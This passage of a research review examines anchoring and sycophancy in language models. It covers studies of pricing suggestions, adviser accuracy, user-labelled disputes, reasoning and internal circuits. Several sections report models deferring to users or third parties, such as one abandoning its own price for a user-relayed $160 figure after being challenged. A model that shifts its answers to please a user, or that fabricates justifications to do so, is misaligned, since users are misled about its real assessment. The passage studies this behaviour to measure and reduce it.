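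The gap between 2.58 and 1.095 comes partly from the probability scale. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 80% accuracy agrees. Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 94%. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1.4. If the adviser disagrees, the correct confidence is 50%, and a fall to zero would give a ratio of 2.7. A model that doubled the weight of all advice in log-odds would have ratios of 1.3 for support and 2.0 for opposition, even though it treated both alike. But in this example, a model that overweighted advice enough to produce 2.58 after opposition would produce about 1.4 after support. The measured 1.095 is lower, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

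The results for the worst adviser, who was right 50% of the time, are easier to interpret. With two options, that is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this fact. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma still changed that answer more than half the time if the adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Some of these changes were noise, because Gemma also changed some answers when it received no advice. But the worthless advice clearly had an effect, even though there was no user's opinion for Gemma to agree with.

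The paper doesn't rule out preference training as the cause. Training that rewards a model for deferring to users may also make it defer to any other speaker, including a fictitious one.

### Prices from an intern and from McKinsey

*How Overconfidence* used an adviser with no job or reputation, whereas *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* attributed a suggested price to familiar sources. The user asked for the launch price of a premium T-shirt and passed on a suggestion from an intern, a colleague, a manager, an unnamed consulting firm, the consultancy McKinsey, another language model or "a previous analysis". The user never gave a price of their own, so all seven sources correspond to the absent third party in the design above.

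Without a suggestion, the average recommended price was $63.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $56.97 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The high and low suggestions were $78 and $52 for Claude and $70 and $47 for GPT, about 20% above and below each model's median price. Each combination of model, source and price had 300 runs. The average shifts give the following anchoring indices.

| Source of the suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
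|---|---:|---:|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Previous analysis | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Both models gave McKinsey's prices more weight than an intern's. Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe GPT as less sensitive to the source, because a $70 suggestion raised its price by about $11 whoever made it. But GPT also drifted upwards. When an intern suggested $58, close to GPT's usual price, its average price rose by $6.07 to about $63, above the suggestion. Once the anchoring index cancels this drift, the difference between sources is clear.

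Neither model followed suggestions without limit. A suggested price of $1,000 raised Claude's average by only $0.48 and GPT's by $5.55. If the models had moved a fixed fraction of the way towards any suggested number, their averages would have risen by hundreds of dollars.

The user's suggestion influenced the models much more after they had given a price. In another set of runs, the user replied to the model's price with "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then introduced the suggestion with "In fact". The table shows how often the models recommended exactly the suggested price, averaged over the sources.

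| Suggested price | Claude, before answering | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, before answering | GPT, after one challenge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 23.2% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| High | 14.8% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted the $160 price in 83.4% of conversations, while GPT never did. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. After the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude recommended $160 and reclassified the shirt as a luxury product.

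Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the change to timing, but the wording changed too. The earlier prompt introduced the price with the fairly neutral "Please also note that". "Are you sure?" followed by "In fact" makes it sound as if the user thinks the model is wrong and the intern is right. Claude's nearly complete agreement may therefore be deference to the user, even though the number came from someone else. The source also stopped mattering much to Claude, which after one challenge adopted the high price 94.8% of the time when it was attributed to an intern and 99.8% when it was attributed to McKinsey. GPT's rates were 15.2% and 67.0%.

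Two more follow-ups would help separate the explanations. The user could ask "Are you sure?" without mentioning a price, or could mention a price from an intern who they say is usually wrong.

### One cause or two

If a model follows an analyst for the same reason that it follows its user, anchoring on the analyst could be a form of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues agree that the two are related, but they argue that sycophancy is one case of a general tendency to revise answers in response to claims in the prompt, with too much weight on the user's claims.

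One study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) on factual multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. It then added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied the claim's source. Claims attributed to experts and reference works changed the models' answers far more often than claims from users did, and sources with a higher stated accuracy had more influence. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

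Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on who would see them. In some prompts they told the model that the user would see its answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence either way. This is evidence against the explanation that a model arrives at the right answer but gives a different one to please the user. It is weaker evidence against preference training as the cause, since training could produce a habit of agreeing even when the user won't see the answer.

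The strongest evidence for a shared cause comes from an experiment on the weights of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported agreement with mistaken users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests. But they became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when those sources were right.

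Other results suggest that users have an influence of their own. In the same experiments, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The separating design counts this difference as sycophancy, unless the models had reason to think the user knew more. Shapira and colleagues also searched for the weights that supported updating on reliable sources, and only about a third of these were among the weights they had linked to sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours seem to share some weights but not all.

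Sycophancy can occur without a number, as in *CheatBench*, where forecasts moved when users gave only an opinion. A number can also shift a forecast when no one gives an opinion, as the phone-battery note may have done in the stock experiment, but this effect looks weak in the newest models. Jhang found that random numbers hardly moved gpt-6.1-sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, while figures from a reliable source moved both considerably. When an analyst's estimate influences such models, they are therefore probably responding more to the analyst than to the number itself. This resembles deference to users, but it's sycophancy only if the model is following the user's apparent view of the analyst.

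Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy reduced the influence of both the user and reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The sizes of the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four large models). These results suggest that the causes of the two influences are not entirely separate.

The same trade-off appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion had a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct in half the cases. A test that measured only sycophancy would favour Opus 5 without showing how often it ignored correct suggestions. The questions were factual, but a forecasting test would also need to measure both.

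Training models to follow Bayes' rule may avoid the trade-off. Atwell and colleagues trained models to prefer the answer closest to what the rule implies from their own probabilities, and report significant reductions in both sycophancy and departures from the rule. This targets excessive changes in a model's answer without rewarding the model for never changing it.

### Ignoring information and never receiving it

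A user who wants an independent forecast can leave their own guess out of the prompt or tell the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these approaches using disputes instead of forecasts. They wrote 60, including one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. They included both sides' full accounts in every prompt and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". The labels are irrelevant to who is right, so any effect they have is an error.

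Swapping the labels moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 in log-odds, about the distance from 1% to 99%. The average shift was 16.10 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the only other model tested.

GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side less when told to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, but it still favoured it. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.94. Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the user's side under every instruction.

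A related test shows why ignoring information is hard. Christian and Mazor asked models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details reduced some average differences between groups but moved individual decisions further from those the models made without the details. For GPT-4.1, the average distance in log-odds rose from 3.85 to 4.64 with this instruction, and to 7.25 when the conversation included a description rewritten without the details and an instruction to consider only that version. The original description was still in the context, and the models couldn't reproduce what they would have answered without it.

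Withholding the information means asking again in a new session. For the disputes, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", then gave the blinded answer to the model whose prompt identified the user's side. GPT-4.1 accepted this answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as knowing sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the original labels were still in the prompt and continued to influence the answer. Either way, using the blinded answer directly would remove the bias.

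For a forecast, the blinded answer is the baseline from the control condition. Using it avoids both anchoring on the number and deference to the user, because the prompt contains neither the figure nor the user's opinion. If the user's guess deserves some weight, a program can combine it with the baseline afterwards. With a baseline of 30%, a guess of 60% and a weight of 0.2 on the guess, the combined forecast is 36%. Someone has to choose the weight, but it will be the same in every conversation, and they can use resolved forecasts to check whether it should be higher or lower.

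Removing too much is also a risk. If a user writes "I'd put this at 60%, because the supplier told me this morning that the parts have arrived," the blinded prompt should omit the 60% but keep the news about the parts. Models don't yet do this editing reliably. Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender and let it write its own blinded prompts, a third of which still contained gendered pronouns. In the disputes, the models rarely requested a blinded answer, and when they did, they often left out information needed to judge the case. A form with one box each for the question, the relevant facts and the user's estimate would separate them before the model receives anything.

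## Why some models resist: certainty, reasoning and training

A figure in the prompt shifts some models' answers much more than others'. To explain the difference, researchers have looked at how certain a model already is of its answer, whether it reasons before answering, and how its developers trained it. Almost all their evidence comes from factual questions and business decisions, not forecasts. Much of it comes from small open models, because anyone can inspect their probabilities and internal calculations.

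### Certainty before the anchor appears

Owusu and Feldman tested whether a model's certainty predicts how much an irrelevant number will affect its answer. They took 50 factual questions, each with a low and a high anchor, from a collection of anchoring experiments on people. One question asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died (he was 78). The low-anchor prompt puts the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64." before the question. The high-anchor prompt changes the number to 79, and the control prompt omits the sentence.

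The models didn't write answers. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability each model gave to nine fixed answers, which for Gandhi were ages from 64 to 79. Certainty is the probability of the most likely answer in the control condition. The anchor's effect is the total variation distance (TVD) between the probabilities with and without it:

$$\text{TVD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left|P_{\text{anchored}}(y_i)-P_{\text{control}}(y_i)\right|.$$

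Suppose a model gives 30% to age 76, 50% to 78 and 20% to 79, and an anchor changes these to 25%, 40% and 35%. The changes are 5, 10 and 15 points, so the total variation distance (TVD) is half of 30 points, or 0.15, meaning that 15% of the probability moved from some answers to others. The model's certainty before the anchor was 0.50, the probability it gave to 78.

In this sense, a model that answers "50%" in 95 of 100 runs is very certain of its answer, even though that answer means the event is as likely to happen as not.

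The six models were the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The distilled versions had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Across all 600 combinations of model, question and anchor, TVD was about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in certainty. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, TVD was not significantly related to the accuracy of the model's baseline answer (p = .48). The main results were the same with 99 questions.

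Confident models therefore seem to resist anchors about equally well whether they are right or wrong. On the Gandhi question, a model that gives 90% to age 72 should move about as little as one that gives 90% to the correct age, 78. This could be useful in forecasting, because a researcher can measure certainty before anyone knows the outcome. However, the fixed answer options limited how wrong a model could be. Even the worst option on the Gandhi question is only 14 years off, so the test may have been unlikely to detect an effect of accuracy.

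### Equal pushes, unequal shifts

Part of the link between certainty and resistance may be arithmetic. An anchor that adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 62%, but from 95% only to 97%. A model that starts at 95% therefore looks much more resistant, even though the anchor shifted its log-odds by the same amount.

The same thing happens with nine answers. If an answer has probability *a* and the anchor adds $\delta$ to its log-odds, its new probability is

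$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\delta}}.$$

The table shows a hypothetical push of 0.5 towards the answer that matches the slot machine. If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, the total variation distance (TVD) equals the increase in that answer's probability.

| Model's baseline | Matching answer before | Matching answer after | TVD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal probability on all nine answers | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0.060 |
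| 90% on another answer, the rest spread evenly | 1.25% | 2.04% | 0.008 |

The uncertain model's TVD is more than seven times as large, although the anchor pushed both models equally hard. A regression of TVD on certainty would have a negative slope here even if certainty gave no protection.

To test whether certainty helps a model resist an anchor, a researcher could calculate how much the anchor changes the log-odds of the matching answer on each question, then regress that change on certainty. A slope near zero would mean that the link between certainty and TVD is arithmetic. If the change is smaller when the model is more certain, certainty does weaken the anchor's effect. The researcher could also apply the average change to every baseline, calculate the TVD this predicts, and test whether certainty explains any of the remaining difference from the observed TVD.

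Owusu and Feldman didn't report either analysis, but they could do both with the probabilities they already have. If the link turned out to be arithmetic, certainty would still help predict how much a model's answers will change, but it wouldn't show that a more certain model is better at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

### What post-training changes

Owusu and Feldman also report that the link between certainty and TVD is steeper after post-training. For the two base models together, TVD was only 0.012 lower for each additional standard deviation of certainty, which could easily be chance. It was 0.084 lower for the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 lower for the distilled ones.

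This may not mean that post-training strengthened the link within each model. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the two base models' certainty scales don't match, so a value that is high for one is ordinary for the other. Analyzing such models together can hide a link that exists in both. Post-training may then have made the scales more alike.

Separate regressions for each model could settle this, but the published ones can't. As described, they give every question its own intercept, and each model has only one certainty value per question. The intercepts absorb all the variation in certainty, so the regressions can't estimate its slope.

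A steeper link also doesn't mean that post-trained models are harder to move. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from the same collection, now in multiple-choice form. It also improved the control by keeping the slot machine sentence but replacing its number with Xs. The table gives the TVD and the shift in the average answer, as a percentage of the range of options.

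| Model | TVD, low anchor | TVD, high anchor | Average answer, low anchor | Average answer, high anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.061 | 0.097 | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.154 | 0.160 | −6.3% | +2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.198 | 0.261 | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.369 | 0.442 | −14.1% | +20.2% |

The TVD was larger after tuning in every comparison, and the average answer moved further in three of the four. These differences between models are much larger than the 0.04 associated with one standard deviation of certainty.

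High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones in both studies. But TVD counts any change in the probabilities, including changes away from the anchor, so a larger TVD doesn't always mean a stronger pull toward the anchor. The tuned Llama's average answer moved almost three times as far after low anchors as after high ones. In the earlier study, low anchors moved the tuned Qwen's average answer in the expected direction on only 50% of questions, no better than chance, and the tuned Llama's on 64%. Some of the measured TVD may come from adding any sentence about a slot machine, since the control had none. The high and low anchors also weren't equally far from each model's baseline, which could make the effect in one direction look stronger.

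### Reasoning and size

The distilled models learned from a reasoning model, but Owusu and Feldman scored their answers without letting them reason first. Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on their dataset, SynAnchors, and did let two large ones reason. The table covers eight of the models and separates the above-or-below questions from those with an irrelevant number.

| Model | Anchoring index, above-or-below | Clear effect, above-or-below | Clear effect, irrelevant number |
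|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

On the above-or-below questions, an effect counts as clear if it is statistically significant and the anchoring index is above 0.4. The index here ignores direction, so a shift away from the anchors raises it too. On the other questions, an effect counts as clear if the difference between answers with and without the number is statistically significant and averages more than 20%.

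Larger models generally did better, especially with irrelevant numbers, but some of this improvement may come from steadier answers. The 20% threshold compares individual answers, so random variation between runs can push a model over it. If a small model's answers are erratic, even a small systematic shift can be enough for it to count as clearly affected.

The benefit of reasoning is less clear. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 above-or-below questions and GPT-4o on 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 with irrelevant numbers. Both reasoning models are also very large, so comparing them with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size.

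Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had no clear effect. They suggest that reasoning dilutes the anchor with other information. But the model could also have mentioned the anchor less because it had little influence from the start.

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, compared reasoning and ordinary models as buyers in simulated price negotiations. They used 161 second-hand listings and ran each condition 322 times. In one condition they told the seller, also a language model, to open above its target price. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic.

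A deal scored 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price the buyer should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the score.

| Buyer | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1, reasoning | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.26 | 0.00 |

A loss of 0.40 equals 28% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices. For an apartment where the buyer hoped to pay $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550, that is about $286.

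Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. This was true of QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5. But without the warning, o1 lost slightly more than GPT-4o, and the warning helped Qwen2.5, which is not a reasoning model, about as much as it helped o1. Reasoning may help a model use a warning, but these results don't show that reasoning is necessary for that.

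In a negotiation, a high opening price can also raise the final price without anchoring anyone's estimate. The seller may hold out for more, and the opening price gives the buyer real information about what the seller might accept. In a forecasting test, the analyst states a figure once and doesn't bargain over the answer.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning more directly. It tested seven models from four families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on five anchoring questions about business decisions from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. Anchors moved the answers of all seven in the expected direction, by 16% of the answer scale on average. The effect ranged from 11% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 20% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning.

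More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in any of these models. Kraishan counted the tokens they used, which often differed from the limit. When the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, GPT-5.1's average use stayed at 116 to 118 and Claude's rose only from 437 to 620. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for many thousands of tokens, and with only five questions it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Each question also had only one anchor, so drift could account for some of the shift.

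Kraishan also had the models restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced the anchoring effect on all five questions, but only by 1.5% of the answer scale on average (p = .057).

### Why studies of strong models disagree

Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in stronger models, while Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both teams tested GPT-4o, so the age of the models can't explain the difference.

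The type of anchor is a better explanation. Lou and Sun's anchors were relevant facts and a named person's predictions. Huang and colleagues' strongest evidence of improvement comes from irrelevant numbers, such as the number of socks in a drawer before a question about trees in the Amazon. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o, the share of questions where the anchor had a clear effect fell from 61.1% to 12.8% for irrelevant numbers, but only from 50.0% to 36.7% for above-or-below questions. A model may treat the number in an above-or-below question as a hint. Jhang's comparison of sources in newer models fits this explanation: gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely ignored random numbers but followed reliable sources.

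The two teams also used different criteria for anchoring. Suppose a model gives steady answers and has an anchoring index of 0.3 on every question. Lou and Sun's significance test would detect anchoring on all of them, while Huang and colleagues would count none, because 0.3 is below their threshold. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how the teams classify moderate shifts.

Knowledge probably also helps models resist anchors. Huang and colleagues chose questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, but a larger model may still know related facts that narrow down the answer. Such facts help less with Lou and Sun's questions, such as the temperature in Ottawa at 1 PM on one particular Sunday. This makes their questions more like real forecasts, even though the events had already happened. A model that resists anchors on factual questions because it knows the answers may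 move further towards an anchor when asked about next year's interest rates.

The type of anchor explains the most, because it accounts for different results from the same model. It also affects how to interpret the shifts that persist. Ignoring the socks is clearly an improvement, but ignoring a competent person's prediction may not be.

### Following the number through the model

Three groups have looked for the anchor's influence in a model's internal calculations or output probabilities, which could help show why a model resists.

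Valencia-Clavijo tested six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, with questions such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. He calculated the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and used these probabilities to find the average answer. To measure the anchor's contribution, he divided the prompt into four parts and tested all 16 ways of including or omitting them. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the average change in an answer's log-probability from adding the anchor. It is similar to the Shapley value but gives every combination equal weight.

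The two measures often disagreed. GPT-Neo-125M's average answer was higher after the high anchor in all ten comparisons, but the anchor's average Banzhaf value was lower in eight. The measures can disagree because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers. If an anchor raises the log-probability of every answer equally, that average rises, but the answers' relative probabilities don't change. If it raises the log-probabilities of high answers and lowers those of low ones, the average answer rises, but the average Banzhaf value may stay the same. The average Banzhaf value therefore doesn't show whether an anchor moves answers up or down.

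Huang and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama-3.1-8B, whose 32 layers process the text in sequence. They recorded the model's internal activations for a normal prompt, then added noise to important words to disrupt the answer. Finally, they restored the original activation for one word at one layer and measured how far the answer probabilities returned to normal.

Huang and colleagues call anchoring "shallow" because the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the layers before the middle. But later layers may use information that earlier ones copied from the anchor to other parts of the text. Restoring the anchor's own activation in later layers would then have little effect, even if the anchor's influence continued there. The test also used only ten questions, all chosen because they had shown clear anchoring.

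Owusu and colleagues estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributes to the log-odds between the correct answer and the anchor's answer, then selected the most important connections. To test a selection, they ran the control prompt but replaced the signals in all the unselected connections with those from the anchored prompt. A score of 1 means the selected connections completely preserved the control result. Random selections of the same size scored about 0.

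For each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors. Connections selected using one type of anchor usually worked for the other too. On low-anchor prompts, the base Qwen model's connections scored 0.917 when selected using low anchors and 0.989 when selected using high anchors. But the tuned Qwen model's score on high-anchor prompts fell from 1.066 to 0.461 when the connections came from low anchors instead of high ones.

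Selections transferred less reliably between base and tuned models, especially for low anchors. The base Qwen model's score fell from 0.917 to 0.291 when the selection came from the tuned version, even though the two selections shared about two thirds of their connections. The tuned Llama model's score fell from 0.408 to 0.166. Larger selections transferred much better. Developers who tried to block anchoring through a few connections in a base model would have to check that the block still worked after post-training.

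The important connections were mostly in early layers in Llama but in middle and later layers in Qwen, so Huang and colleagues' result from a single Llama model doesn't show that anchoring is shallow in general. These connections also may not be specific to anchoring. Random selections are a fairly weak comparison, and the same connections might carry any number from the prompt to the answer, including a useful one. Comparing them with the connections that carry a reliable source's figure would show whether blocking the anchor would also block that figure.

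### From small models to current systems

The internal details are unlikely to carry over to the leading commercial systems. The important layers differ even between two models of similar size, and the few connections that matter in a base model may not be the ones that matter after post-training. Current systems also usually reason in writing before answering, while these tests measured the probability of an immediate answer. An anchor can affect a long answer at many points, and the model may recall a fact or do a calculation that replaces its first estimate.

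The effect is also much weaker in some newer models. In Jhang's experiment, for example, random numbers had little effect on the answers of two of them. An explanation of how slot machines shift the estimates of a model with 8 billion parameters may therefore describe something that hardly happens in these newer models, at least when they have learned the relevant facts.

The link between certainty and resistance is more likely to carry over to forecasting, because the arithmetic behind it applies to any probability distribution. Researchers can test it without access to a model's internal probabilities. They could ask each forecasting question 50 times without an anchor, measure how closely the answers agree, and then ask again with a slot machine's number included. If the newest models resist random numbers on factual questions mainly because they are certain of the answers, they should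 resist less when their forecasts vary more between runs.

Certainty could be a disadvantage when the anchor comes from a competent analyst. If the analyst's errors are independent of the model's and half as large, the analyst's estimate should get a weight of 0.8, however much the model's forecasts vary between runs. If a model moves less when it is more certain, and its certainty is only weakly related to its accuracy, it will sometimes give the analyst's estimate far too little weight.
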